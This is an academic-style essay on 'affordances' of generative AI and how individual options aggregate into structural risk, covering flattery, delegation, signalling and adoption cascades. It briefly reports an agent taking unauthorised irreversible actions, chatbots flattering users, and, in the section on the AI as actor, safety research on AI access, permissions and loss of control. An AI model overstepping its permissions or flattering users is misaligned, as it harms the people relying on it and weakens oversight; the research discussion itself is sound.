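| Trust in the model's performance | +0.30 |
| Trust in the model's morals | +0.31 |

These statements came after a single conversation, so they may overstate what people would do a week later. In one exploratory measure Lee reports, the share of people who apologised or admitted a fault fell from 75% to 50%.

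The other person in the quarrel may not get an apology, even if they have never used a chatbot. The result also gives AI companies an incentive to keep their models flattering, since a company that makes its model less flattering risks losing users to one that doesn't.

### Handing over a task

Older software mostly carried out one command at a time. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that people give AI agents vague instructions, so the agents have to make many decisions about how to do the task. For example, an agent told to tidy an inbox has to choose between archiving old messages and deleting them.

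In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) had 73 undergraduates complete 16 tasks on a website, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group used only the menus, another could also ask an AI assistant, and the third was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. The assistant reduced clicking, scrolling and moving between pages, but the students who had it finished no faster. Their time included writing requests, waiting for the assistant and checking its work. The benefit would therefore not appear in an account of incentives based only on time.

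The students delegated deletions about as readily as harmless tasks. This result may not carry over to real work, because the posts and users existed only for the experiment and mistakes had no consequences for the students. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant, so the same assistant may change some people's working days far more than others'.

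People do seem to mind when an agent takes a risky step they did not ask for. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students gave five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. They often tolerated imperfect results, but not unauthorised actions that were irreversible or visible to others. This is compatible with the larger experiment, because the students there had ordered the deletions themselves.

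*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 American adults about 45 scenarios, found a similar preference. Respondents would let AI do substantial parts of a task but wanted to keep oversight, approval or the final decision. Those who expected to save money wanted more automation, and those who feared losing personal fulfilment wanted less. The survey recorded what people said they wanted, but in practice someone with many approvals waiting may grant them without reading them.

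### The empty box

Unlike a menu, which lists what a program can do, a chatbot's prompt box accepts almost any request and gives little indication of which ones will work. *Texterial* (2026), a proposal for new writing tools that draws on a preliminary user study, describes two resulting problems. Users often don't know what the model can do or what to expect from it, and they struggle to specify what they want because they can phrase a request in any way. In Gaver's terms, many of the model's affordances are hidden.

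Users can also miss generative AI's faults. Godwin-Jones (2024), in *Distributed agency in second language learning and teaching through generative AI*, says chatbots offer language learners corrections, exercises and a patient conversation partner. But the models of the time were weaker at adapting what they wrote to the situation and the person addressed. An apology to a landlord might be grammatically perfect but far too intimate. A learner would have trouble noticing this, and the confident, fluent style makes the text seem reliable.

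Some people face higher barriers to using generative AI than others. *From Access to Realized Affordances* (2026) compared university students in three settings with different AI platforms, languages of use and academic practices. It calls the possibilities that become usable in practice "realized affordances", and these can be far fewer than a platform nominally offers. A student who gets a poor answer may switch to another language or platform, reword the request or check the answer elsewhere. A student with only one platform, and only one language that it handles badly, has fewer of these options.

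Godwin-Jones likewise mentions practical constraints on less privileged learners. The experiment on delegation could not detect a language barrier because all its participants were native English speakers.

### What an authority can do with it

The term "AI" covers systems that have very different affordances. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) sort the systems governments use into five classes. They separate two classes only where a technical difference changes what someone can do, for example whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect the reasoning behind it. They call these boundaries "affordance thresholds".

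| Class | How it works | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People write the rules | Florida's benefits system, ACCESS | Officials can trace a decision to a written rule |
| Glass-box | The system learns rules that experts can read | A Pennsylvania county's tool that scores the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 | Decisions can reflect past cases, and auditors can see what raises a score |
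| Black-box | The system learns rules that even experts cannot readily inspect | Amazon's abandoned program for screening CVs | It copes with images and other messy data, but its decisions are harder to justify or contest |
| General-purpose | An outside company trains a broad model, which the authority adapts | New York City's MyCity chatbot | The authority needs no AI engineers, but controls less |
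| Agentic | The system pursues a goal over many steps | Estonia's planned upgrade of its chatbot Bürokratt | It can act across several agencies, so officials have to supervise it while it runs |

The MyCity chatbot illustrates the loss of control. It wrongly told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues blame the city for relying on the model's general competence without testing it enough on local rules.

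Their typology is better than a general claim about AI at showing for whom things become easier. But under it, an improvement in accuracy alone crosses no threshold, even though accuracy can change an authority's incentives considerably. Suppose an office decides 10,000 claims a year, each wrong decision costs €500, and a human check costs €30 per claim and catches every error. If the system gets 10% of claims wrong, its errors cost €500,000, so it is worth spending €300,000 to check every claim. If it gets 2% wrong, the errors cost €100,000 and the office has a reason to stop checking. If it does, citizens lose the human check, although the system is still in the same class.

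Rystrøm and colleagues derived the thresholds from earlier research rather than measuring them in government offices. They also examined 91 highly cited papers published between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 55% gave too little detail to identify the kind of system studied, 41% drew at least one conclusion broader than their evidence supported, and none studied an agentic system. A second researcher reviewed each flagged passage and removed 14% of the flags, but could not add any, so the true rates may be higher. Much of the literature about "AI in government" is therefore not a reliable guide to how chatbots affect public offices.

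### A pitch whose readers do not see the tool

In the cases so far, people know they are using a tool. *Ghost Framing Theory* (Nyilasy, 2026) considers people who may not know that what they receive was made with one. It opens with Gary Johnson III, co-founder of a coffee company, who won $35,000 in a start-up competition after using ChatGPT to help write his whole application and turn the business plan into ten slides.

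Nyilasy lists five things that generative AI offers someone who has to persuade investors:

- **Generativeness:** it produces a lot of material from very little input.
- **Extreme combinatorics:** it turns a heap of notes, figures and emails into one coherent story.
- **Tone repertoire:** it can write in the style that a given investor expects.
- **Velocity and energy:** it works fast and never tires.
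- **Shared substratum:** it draws on the vast body of human writing in its training data.

Investors can use the same tools to screen pitches, summarise them for colleagues and send feedback. Nyilasy makes three predictions. Founders who use AI will do better at the first stage than equally good founders who don't. When investors also screen with AI, this advantage will grow, and founders who write without AI will be more likely to be screened out. The effect of investors' AI use on this advantage will fade as founders and investors get to know each other.

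The second prediction matters most for structural risk because the effect it describes would penalise non-users. None of the three predictions has been tested directly. Nyilasy cites an investment fund's blind comparison in which 80% of 500 investors and business owners found pitches by GPT-4 more convincing than human ones. That result is relevant to the first prediction but not to screening by AI.

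Nyilasy adds two properties to affordance theory. "Transitivity" means that what a tool enables one person to do also enables someone else to act. In this case, an investor can now fund a clearly presented idea. "Visibility" is whether that other person can tell that a tool was used. Founders may hide their use of a tool because they fear investors would see it as cheating, although Johnson declared his use of ChatGPT and still won.

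The theory somewhat overestimates what investors can perceive. They used to be able to learn something about a founder from polished writing, but a founder's undisclosed use of a chatbot can prevent this without their noticing. To judge the founder, investors need to perceive what the chatbot offered the founder.

### New abilities behind the same screen

An update to a generative AI system can give users new options even if the users haven't changed, whereas the climber gained them by putting on stilts. Rystrøm and colleagues note that within about a decade chatbots have gone from following fixed conversation trees to acting as general-purpose agents, while the chat window has looked much the same. Warren's measurements stayed valid because a staircase keeps its height, but measurements of what generative AI lets people do can't be assumed to stay valid.

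A person who asked a chatbot to check a contract in 2023 and got nonsense may never try again, and so miss an ability the current model has. Measurements also go out of date. The results on flattery, for instance, describe particular models, and a later version may flatter users less or more. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore advise researchers to name the exact version they studied.

Updates can also take away things users value. Klenk mentions "update blues", the grief some users feel when an update changes a chatbot they had grown attached to.

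The provider can change what a model refuses just as quickly, because the model usually runs on the provider's computers. In an extreme case on 12 June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (post reproduced in Willison, 2026).

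Users lost access to the models, which is more drastic than a new rule about which requests to refuse, but such a rule could reach every user just as fast. Gergely points out in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the suspended models included the one that had rewritten Bun. A team planning a similar project that June would have lost that option, even though its own code and skills had not changed.

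An organisation can partly protect itself by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. It then keeps the abilities it has, but it needs suitable hardware and people who can maintain the system. Many of the users who already face the highest barriers therefore cannot protect themselves this way.

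## Is the concept too vague to explain anything?

Studies of generative AI use the word "affordance" for very different things. Nyilasy counts speed as an affordance, which is a property of the chatbot. Klenk uses the word for an experience that the chatbot's output invites. *Artificial Intelligence in Secondary Education* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in schools, defines affordances as the "capabilities and advantages" a technology can provide. That definition would exclude Gibson's example of a cliff, which affords falling off. Critics have argued since at least 2005 that a word used this loosely cannot explain anything. If they are right, the concept of affordances cannot supply the step that structural accounts of AI risk leave out.

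### One word for features, perceptions, uses and outcomes

Designers, psychologists and communication researchers have all stretched the meaning of "affordance". Norman wrote in *Affordances and Design* that in design the term had acquired "a life far beyond the original meaning". *On the Evolution of a Radical Concept* finds that in experimental psychology, too, the concept has moved far from what Gibson intended.

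Bossetta (2024), in *The Problems with Social Media Affordances and Digital Political Campaigning*, shows that communication scholars have applied the word "affordance" to features (hashtags), actions (sharing posts) and capabilities (targeted advertising). Ronzhyn, Cardenal and Batlle Rubio (2023), in *Defining affordances in social media research*, complain of "conceptual blurring", but their own definition covers the "perceived, actual, or imagined properties" of social media that enable or constrain its use. Bossetta objects that this definition excludes almost nothing.

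The ambiguity of "affordance" matters most in causal claims. If the word can mean either a share button or the act of sharing, "affordances increased sharing" might mean that the button led people to share more, or only that people shared more.

The education researcher Martin Oliver concluded in 2005 that the term "affordance" was "redundant as an analytic concept". Wright and Parchoma set out his reasoning in *Technologies for learning* (2011). Gibson held that affordances exist whether or not anyone recognises them, so a researcher who tries to identify everything an object affords can only speculate. Norman's version added what users perceive, but still referred to all the "possible" relationships between people and objects. Oliver also thought that a shared word with inconsistent meanings makes a field look more coherent than it is. He proposed instead studying how people describe technologies.

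The argument that an object's possibilities are endless seems weak, because nobody needs a complete list of them. Warren, for example, measured one action on one kind of object. Wright and Parchoma show, almost by accident, that claims about affordances can be tested. Many papers on mobile learning held that phones afford learning "anytime, anywhere", so Wright and Parchoma tried to read journal articles from their university library on an iPhone and an HTC Desire. It sometimes worked, but often the network dropped, the login failed, the battery ran out or sunlight made the screen unreadable. Studying only how people describe phones would not have revealed these problems.

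### Imagined affordances

Peter Nagy and Gina Neff argued in 2015 that communication scholars had borrowed an outdated definition of affordance from psychology. It neither matched how psychologists used the term nor helped the study of media, because it focused on what a technology lets rational users do and neglected their expectations and feelings. To fix this, Nagy and Neff proposed "imagined affordances", which arise between what users expect, what the technology does and what its designers intended.

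Their main example is Facebook's news feed. In research they cite, more than half of users did not know that an algorithm selected the posts they saw. Many of these people blamed themselves for missing friends' posts. They had imagined that the feed showed every post, and acted on that belief.

Expectations clearly belong in an explanation of behaviour, but less clearly in the definition of an affordance. Gaver's vocabulary already covers the case of the feed, which had the false affordance of showing everything. Separating what users believe from what the technology makes possible also helps explain what happens next. A student's belief that a chatbot looks up references explains why the student asks for some, but whether those references exist depends on the chatbot.

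### Studying the platform instead

Bossetta would drop the word "affordance". Researchers who study campaigns usually argue that platforms have different designs, that these give them different affordances, and that campaigns therefore use them differently. Bossetta accepts that the designs differ but doubts the other two claims. Facebook lets a campaign upload a list of voters and show them an advertisement, while on TikTok a campaign can pay influencers whose followers it wants to reach. Both platforms afford targeted political advertising, so describing them by that affordance misses the difference that matters. Campaigns also often ignore such differences. In the 2019 Canadian election, they posted most of their content unchanged on several platforms.

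In *Social Media Digital Architectures*, Bossetta (2023) recommends studying a platform's "technical protocols", the coded rules that determine what users can post, whom they can contact and what they see. For example, many apps cut off the post at the bottom of the screen, which prompts people to scroll and so exposes them to advertisements. A researcher can study that design choice without deciding whether "scrollability" is an affordance.

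This is good advice for many claims, but it does not prevent circular reasoning. Activists in Greece organised an anti-austerity protest of more than 20,000 people overnight through a Facebook page, while only 6% of citizens' tweets about the movement called for action. Bossetta suggests that Facebook's pages, events and groups explain the difference. This may be right, but it was also proposed after the event, and the two platforms may have had different users.

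Bossetta also argues that if an affordance is a relationship between user and technology, it cannot cause anything, because only the variables underlying a relationship have effects. Warren's stair study suggests that a relationship can at least help explain behavior, because the useful predictor was the ratio of riser height to leg length. A researcher could report the two measurements without using the word "affordance", but would still need to compare them.

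A description of the platform leaves out even more when the platform is a chatbot. Bossetta's method relies on features visible on the screen, and a prompt box shows little of what the model can do.

### Not a feature, not an outcome, and a matter of degree

*Explicating Affordances*, a 2017 review by Evans, Pearce, Vitak and Treem, examined 82 works on communication and found that some of the "affordances" in them did not meet commonly accepted definitions. It proposed that an affordance must not be a feature of the technology, must not be an outcome of using it, and must vary in degree. For example, a phone's camera is a feature, being able to record a conversation is an affordance, and a recording that ends a politician's career is an outcome. The ability to record varies in degree because recording is easier in a quiet room than in a crowd.

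The criteria sort out three common claims about AI:

| Claim | Not a feature? | Not an outcome? | Matter of degree? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI affords cheating" | Yes | Unclear: "cheating" can mean the opportunity or the offence | Yes, for the opportunity | Passes only if reworded |
| "AI affords cheap text" | Yes, if it means producing text cheaply | Yes: the possibility exists even if nobody uses it | Yes: the cost differs between users and kinds of text | Passes |
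| "AI affords job loss" | Yes | No | Yes, but as an outcome | Fails |

The claim about cheating needs rewording because the same essay can be cheating in one course and permitted in another, even though the chatbot did the same thing in both cases. A wording that avoids this problem is "AI lets a student hand in a passable essay without writing it." One can then ask how good the essay is, how long it takes and how likely the teacher is to notice.

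Careful wording cannot fix the claim that "AI affords job loss", because losing a job is not an action that AI offers to the person who loses it. AI may instead offer employers the option of getting the same work from fewer people. Suppose ten writers produce 200 product descriptions a week, and AI doubles what each can produce. The firm then needs only five writers if customers still want 200 descriptions, but all ten if lower prices raise demand to 400. The affordance is the same in both cases, so the difference in job losses comes from demand. Saying that AI "affords" job loss hides the aggregation gap by making a result for a whole workforce sound like a property of the tool.

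Frey (2023), in *Reconsidering a multivalent concept*, similarly distinguishes affordances from outcomes and counts "structures" among the outcomes. On that view, affordances can lead to a structural effect, but the effect is never itself an affordance.

The requirement of degrees can be made exact. Franchak and Adolph (2014) argue that affordances are not simply present or absent. They measure how likely a person is to succeed at each size of an obstacle and fit a curve to the results. One common curve for tasks that get harder as they get bigger is:

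P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^((x − m) / s))

Here x is the size of the task, m is the size at which the person succeeds half the time, and s is how gradually the success rate falls as the task grows. For example, x might be the length of a contract that someone tries to summarise correctly with a chatbot. If m is 30 pages for a lawyer and 20 for a tenant, and s is 5 pages for both (all invented values), the lawyer succeeds with a 25-page contract 73% of the time and the tenant 27%. Researchers could test these figures by giving lawyers and tenants contracts to summarise with a chatbot.

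Questionnaires have been less decisive. Rice and colleagues expected to find 11 affordances of social media in organisations, but found only six when they analysed people's answers statistically. *Extending Rice Et Al. (2017)* (2021) disputed that number, using another method and two new samples. Counting correct summaries leaves less room for such disagreements, but it measures only one action at a time.

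The criteria exclude some items in recent lists, including Nyilasy's "velocity". But a claim can meet all three and still be false. "AI lets anyone win a lawsuit without a lawyer" describes an action that could be more or less possible, but we would have to check court results to find out whether the claim is true.

### When the AI is the actor

In robotics, the actor is a machine. A kitchen robot's software may process a camera image of a mug, mark the handle as something to grasp, and estimate how likely the gripper is to succeed. This use of the concept stays fairly close to Gibson's, since the estimate for the same mug would be different for a robot with a wider gripper, but roboticists usually drop his claim that perception is direct.

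AI safety researchers use the word differently. A 2023 paper from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, defines available affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" that an AI system has. A model's capabilities and tendencies determine what it could do, and its affordances determine which of those capabilities it can currently use. Together, these shape its behaviour. For example, a model may be able to write a fraudulent email, but it cannot send one without access to an email account. The paper recommends that auditors examine any proposal to change a system's affordances.

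Later work has kept this meaning. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts computing power, software tools and internet access as affordances of the systems that AI companies use internally. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates affordances from permissions, the authorisations that govern how a system may use its affordances. Under this distinction, an email account is an affordance, and a rule that a person must approve each message limits the system's permissions.

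Gibson's affordances depend partly on the actor's abilities, whereas Apollo treats abilities as a separate link. Apollo's usage is therefore closest to Turvey's, which places the affordance in the environment alone. It fits the 2017 criteria less well, because an email account looks more like a feature than a possibility for action.

Safety researchers are more careful than many social scientists to distinguish what an actor can do from what it does or is pushed to do. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) includes a scale for the "action affordances" in a test scenario. A conversation in which the model can only give advice scores 1, and one that gives it broad, direct powers scores 10. Graders must ignore whether the model uses those powers, and they score separately how hard its instructions push it towards the behaviour under test.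 In Davis and Chouinard's grades, by contrast, "encourage" means both that an action is available and that the design favours it.

The two senses can be confused because they often apply to the same event. If a company connects an AI agent to its bank account, the agent gains an affordance in Apollo's sense, and the accountant gains the option to stop paying invoices by hand. Structural accounts are mainly about the accountant and the company, but their incentives can also affect what access the agent gets. *AI Behind Closed Doors* points out that giving a system more affordances may bring a competitive advantage, and Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to widen such access. Neither measures how strong that pressure is.

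### Explaining or only redescribing

Rappert's warning about circular explanations still applies even if the concept is precisely defined. "Students cheat with AI because AI affords it" explains nothing if the only evidence for the affordance is that students cheat.

The blog post *fcking affordances how do they work* (2011) partly answers this question. Saying that salt dissolves because it is soluble sounds just as empty, but solubility depends on the chemistry of salt and the electrical charges of water molecules, which a chemist can study before putting any salt in water. An affordance likewise needs to depend on something a researcher can examine before anyone acts, such as the mark a chatbot's essay receives.

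In *Can affordances be reasons?*, the philosophers Starzak and Schlicht (2023) raise a different problem. A situation affords a person many actions at once, so affordances alone do not explain why the person chose one of them. The student with a chatbot could also have written the essay alone, asked a friend to write it or gone to bed. Some theorists reply that certain affordances "solicit" action, as a door handle does when someone wants to enter a closed room. Starzak and Schlicht answer that the explanation must still include the person's concerns, which are often social or political.

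This problem is less damaging to an account based on incentives, because payoffs explain the choice and the affordance only has to explain what changed. If students care as much about marks and honesty as they did last year, but a new tool has made one option much easier, the tool can explain why more of them take it.

An affordance claim does this job when it meets three conditions: a researcher specifies it before the outcome, it varies between users as predicted, and it disappears when someone removes the feature. Suppose a university has a chatbot attempt two assignments before term. Its general essay gets 65 marks out of 100, but its report on an experiment it has not seen gets 35. The researchers could then predict that:

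- marks for take-home essays will rise, but marks for lab reports will not;
- the rise will be largest among students whose own essays would get about 45;
- it will vanish when students write their essays in a supervised room without the chatbot.

Each prediction could fail. Essay marks might rise just as much in the supervised room, for instance, which would suggest better teaching.

Removing a feature is a poor test of its effect if people can find a substitute. When Anthropic disabled two of its models in June 2026, their users could turn to other companies' models. If those users had carried on much as before, that wouldn't have shown that the disabled models offered them nothing. The supervised room is a better test because it removes every chatbot at once.

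An option's effects can also last after the option is gone, as the experiment with X's feed suggested. A student who has let a chatbot write every essay for two years may have weaker skills and do worse in the supervised room than one who never had a chatbot. The researchers would therefore also need to compare these students with some who never used one.

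## How one user's options become everyone's incentives

A chatbot that can write a passable essay gives a student a new option. If teachers then stop trusting take-home essays and replace them with exams, the chatbot has also changed how much a classmate who has never used one gains from working carefully on an essay. Research on affordances can describe the student's new option precisely, but it rarely explains the effect on the classmate. This missing step is the aggregation gap, and sociologists were arguing about versions of it long before anyone applied it to AI.

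### Coleman's diagram

The American sociologist James Coleman drew the problem as a diagram in 1986, and sociologists often call it "Coleman's boat". As Ylikoski (2021) explains in *Understanding the Coleman boat*, it has four points joined by arrows. For the translators whose deadlines became shorter, the points would be:

- **A, a large-scale change:** an AI translation program goes on sale.
- **B, people's situations:** a translator can draft a manual in a day.
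- **C, what people do:** most translators start using the program.
- **D, a large-scale result:** agencies allow two days for a manual instead of five.

The arrows lead from A to B to C to D. The people in the middle can also be firms or governments.

Coleman thought his colleagues paid too little attention to the arrow from C to D. His favourite example was Max Weber's argument that Protestantism helped to produce capitalism. Weber argued that Protestant doctrine gave believers values that changed how they approached work and money. But Coleman found him "almost totally silent" on how the behaviour of many such people added up to a capitalist economy.

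Many structural accounts of AI do not explain how people's separate acts combine into one outcome. Affordances and mediation both belong mainly to the arrow from A to B, since affordances alter people's opportunities and mediation alters what they notice and value. Raub (2023), in *Coleman's Diagram*, labels the arrow from C to D "transformation rules", the rules that turn many separate acts into one outcome. Drawing this arrow does not specify the rules, and *Explanation in Sociology and Coleman's Diagram* (2026) warns against confusing the diagram with an explanation.

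Group outcomes are seldom the simple sum of what individuals want. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, families who don't want a segregated neighbourhood can still end up in one, because each family that moves changes the mix in both the area it leaves and the area it joins. The segregation is therefore not evidence that the residents wanted it. Similarly, even if every firm in an industry uses AI, it doesn't follow that the firms are glad to have it.

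The sociologist Mark Carrigan, in *Human agency beyond platform structuralism and platform voluntarism*, describes two ways of writing about online platforms. Some writers treat users as passive and shaped by the platform, while others treat the platform as the sum of its users' intentions. Neither group has to explain how one user's behaviour affects another's.

Ylikoski's remedy is an extra arrow from C back to B, because what some people do changes other people's opportunities and beliefs. The example is a study by Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of the US News rankings of American law schools:

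1. The rankings let applicants compare schools without knowing anything about legal education, and many applicants chose by them.
2. Most deans had considered the rankings incompetent and harmful. Once applicants relied on them, the deans had to care, and the work of their admissions and careers staff changed.
3. Employers could now use the rankings to judge graduates, which made a school's rank matter more to the value of its degree. This put more pressure on the deans.

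The deans themselves had no use for the rankings, but their incentives changed because the rankings made comparison easier for other people. Structural accounts attribute this kind of effect to AI.

One can put the extra arrow into the definition of an incentive. If *n* is the number of other people who act in a certain way, a person's incentive to do the same is:

value of acting, given *n* − value of not acting, given *n* − cost of acting

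A new tool makes an activity easier for its users. If neither value depends on *n*, this doesn't change anyone else's incentives. For example, someone who starts dictating a diary to a chatbot gives nobody else a reason to keep one or to stop. If either value does depend on *n*, the tool's users raise *n* and so change everyone else's incentives, including those of people for whom the activity became no easier.

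With wages, the values clearly depend on other people. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by economists and other scientists, treats measuring how AI changes people's productivity as only a first step. The eventual effect on pay and employment depends on where workers lose jobs, where employers need more workers, and what follows from workers moving between the two.

AI agents that interact raise the same difficulty. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which populations of agents developed strong collective biases that testing each agent separately would have missed, because the individual agents had none.

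### When everybody can write the letter

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) works out one transformation rule in detail. An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be and has to go by visible characteristics. Applicants can't change some of these, such as their age, but they can acquire others, such as education, at a cost. Spence called the ones they can acquire signals. A signal can distinguish good applicants from the rest only if it costs the good ones less, because otherwise everyone would invest in it equally.

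In Spence's example, some people produce 1 unit and others produce 2, and the employer pays each applicant what it expects them to produce. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but it costs the first group 1 per unit and the second group only ½. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Then:

- the less productive stay away from education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, so *y*\* must be above 1;
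- the more productive get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, so *y*\* must be below 2.

If *y*\* is anywhere between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education. The employer then sees that its educated workers produce more, which confirms its initial belief.

A tailored application letter can work the same way. Suppose being seen as able is worth 2 hours of effort to any applicant, and the letter takes an able applicant 1 hour to write and anyone else 3 hours. Able applicants gain 2 − 1 = 1 hour by writing it. The others would lose an hour, so they don't write one, and a letter therefore shows that its writer is able.

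Now suppose AI cuts the time a letter takes to 0.1 hours for able applicants and 0.2 hours for less able ones, and that its letters look the same as those written without it. At first employers still trust the letter, so a less able applicant gains 1.8 hours by sending one, and everyone writes. If the two types are equally common, employers learn from the people they hire that only half of the letter-writers are able. A letter is then worth 1 hour to its writer instead of 2.

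| Gain from sending a letter, in hours | By hand, before AI | With AI, once everyone writes | By hand, once everyone writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able applicant | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Less able applicant | 2 − 3 = −1 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

The able applicant who writes without the tool has the same ability as before and sends the same letter, but the gain from writing it has dropped from an hour to nothing. The tool affected this applicant by changing what employers believe.

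People keep writing letters from which employers learn nothing because employers assume that anyone who doesn't send one is less able. Since everyone sends one, employers never hire anyone without a letter, so they never see evidence against the assumption. If employers ignored letters, they would treat every applicant as average and nobody would need to write one. That arrangement would be just as stable and would save everyone effort.

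In the model, the effect of AI also depends on how much it shortens the time the less able need to write a letter. If they still need more than 2 hours, AI saves the able some time and changes nothing else. Between 2 hours and 1, the letter gradually loses its meaning. At 1.5 hours, for instance, a third of the less able would write one, which would reduce the value of a letter to 1.5 hours and leave the rest no reason to join them. Below 1 hour, they all write one. Knowing only that AI "makes applications easier" is therefore not enough to predict whether employers will stop trusting them.

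AI leaves Spence's condition intact, since able applicants still need half as much time as the others to write the letter, but those times no longer match the reward. Employers could restore the match by asking for more than 10 but fewer than 20 times as much tailored writing, which would take able applicants between 1 and 2 hours and less able applicants between 2 and 4. Able applicants would then spend longer on applications than they did before AI, and an applicant without AI would need more than 10 hours.

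The collapse of a signal can leave applicants better off on average. In the letter example, the gain from applying, averaged over both types, rises from 0.5 to 0.85 hours because applicants waste less effort on proving themselves. Less able applicants get most of this increase, while able applicants who use AI lose a little. Spence likewise found that the less productive group would be better off without the signal. The main losers in the example are able people who write by hand and employers who can no longer tell applicants apart. The employers' loss depends on the cost of a bad hire, which the example leaves out.

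### When two firms bring in ninety-seven others

In the letter example, the cost has to fall a long way before anyone else notices. In another kind of model, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, a small change can have a large effect. Each person or firm has a threshold, the number of others who must act before it does.

Suppose there are 100 firms. One adopts an AI system regardless of what the others do. Two will adopt once 2 others have, and the remaining 97 will adopt once 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 99 others have. The first firm adopts, but no other firm will adopt when only one has, so adoption stops there.

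If the two thresholds drop from 2 to 1, both firms follow the first, which makes three adopters. That is enough for the firm with a threshold of 3, which makes four, and so on until all 100 have adopted. Lowering only one of the two thresholds would have the same result.

The average threshold has barely moved, from 49.51 to 49.49, so a survey of these 100 firms before and after the change would show almost no difference in their willingness to adopt. Ylikoski concludes from Granovetter's models that the average attitude of a group can reveal very little about what the group will do.

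A threshold can come from ordinary costs. Suppose each firm that uses the system takes €1,000 of business a year from every firm that does not. A firm for which adopting costs €2,000 a year more than it saves will wait until two rivals have adopted. If two such firms keep their accounts in Polish, and an update that handles Polish saves each of them another €1,000 a year, their thresholds fall from two rivals to one. The update does not change how useful the system is to the other 97 firms.

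Those 97 adopt anyway. The last of them pays €99,000 a year because its 99 rivals would otherwise take that much of its business. Once everyone has adopted, no firm has an advantage, and together they pay about €4.9 million a year to keep the customers they started with. Nobody misused the system, and it never malfunctioned. Customers might benefit, but the firms would have been better off if the update had never appeared.

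Withdrawing the update would not reverse the adoption. The two Polish-language firms would again need 2 adopters before joining, but they now see 99, so they and all the other firms would stay. This complicates the test of removing a feature to see whether its effect disappears, because here the effect would remain even though the feature caused it.

The chain is also fragile, because in the example each adoption is just enough to trigger the next. If the firm with a threshold of 10 had a threshold of 15 instead, adoption would stop at 10 firms and the other 90 would carry on as before. One reluctant firm can therefore spare many others the pressure to adopt, which leaves more room for choice than most talk of an inevitable race suggests. This fragility also makes adoption very hard to predict, because someone who knew exactly what the AI could do for each firm would still need to know every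 firm's threshold. Real firms probably don't know their own thresholds, and they may care more about which rivals have adopted than how many.

### Affordance research inside organisations

Some researchers have tried to extend the concept of affordances from individuals to groups. In *When Does Technology Use Enable Network Change in Organizations?* (2013), Paul Leonardi studied two groups of car engineers who had received new simulation software. Leonardi reported that for more than three months, the engineers used different features and kept asking the same colleagues for advice. Then one group settled on a common set of features. Its members could now compare their simulations, an ability Leonardi called a shared affordance, and they began to consult different colleagues.

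In *A Theory of Organization-EHR Affordance Actualization* (2014), Diane Strong and her colleagues studied a medical group introducing electronic health records. They defined "actualisation" as the actions a person takes to use an affordance and get a concrete result. The benefit to the organisation depended on how fully and consistently its staff did this, and on whether their uses served the organisation's goals. For example, a doctor who records allergies in the standard field makes the record safer for the next doctor, but the next doctor can't rely on an empty field if half the staff type allergies into their notes instead.

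In both studies, a group's affordances are more than the sum of its members', because the value of using a feature depends on how many colleagues use it the same way. However, the evidence comes from two groups of engineers and one medical organisation, and one of the groups of engineers might have converged for another reason.

The organisations also differ from markets, because engineers in one firm want compatible results and a hospital's managers can tell everyone to use the same field. Nobody was in charge of the 100 firms, and each adopted even though the overall result was against its interest. Shared affordances explain how people achieve something together, but not the structural risk that people who each respond sensibly to the others will produce a result none of them wanted.

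### Competition as the rival explanation

Affordances may matter less than competition. The historian Lynn White Jr. compared an invention to an open door that nobody has to walk through. In a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe accepted the image but added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups may ignore a new technology, but if one gains an advantage from it, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group. Dafoe had set out this view in 2015 under the name "military–economic adaptationism".

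Dafoe starts from historical trends that look too regular, or too unwelcome, to be just the result of what people were trying to achieve. For instance, the average person's health probably got worse in the long period after societies took up farming, and some groups resisted such changes. On this view, a technology's affordances explain why it is useful, but it takes competition to explain why everyone ends up with it.

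Competition can also raise the share of firms using AI by eliminating those that don't, an effect that no account of individual choice covers. Suppose five of ten translation agencies adopt AI and the other five refuse on principle until they go bankrupt. Every surviving agency now uses AI, although none of the ten reversed its decision. In Coleman's diagram, the large-scale result has changed without anybody responding to a new incentive. This selection would work even if the people in the failing agencies had never noticed what AI could do.

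But competition alone cannot explain the change. Translation agencies competed just as hard ten years earlier without setting two-day deadlines. Ylikoski suggests reading each arrow in the diagram as a claim about what makes a difference against a set of background conditions, which settles much of the dispute. Agencies were competing both before and after AI, so the cheaper draft explains what changed between the two periods. When an agency is compared with a tax office that has the same software, competition explains the difference.

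The two views make more clearly different predictions where competition is weak. If competition drives nearly all adoption, a tax office should adopt AI slowly, and its staff should be able to refuse it or drop it again without much loss. If saving effort is reason enough, the office should adopt AI wherever it makes the work easier. A tax office is an imperfect test, because a finance ministry that cuts its budget can put as much pressure on it as a rival would. A better test might be to compare hospitals in towns that have only one with hospitals in towns that have several, provided the hospitals were similar in size and budget.

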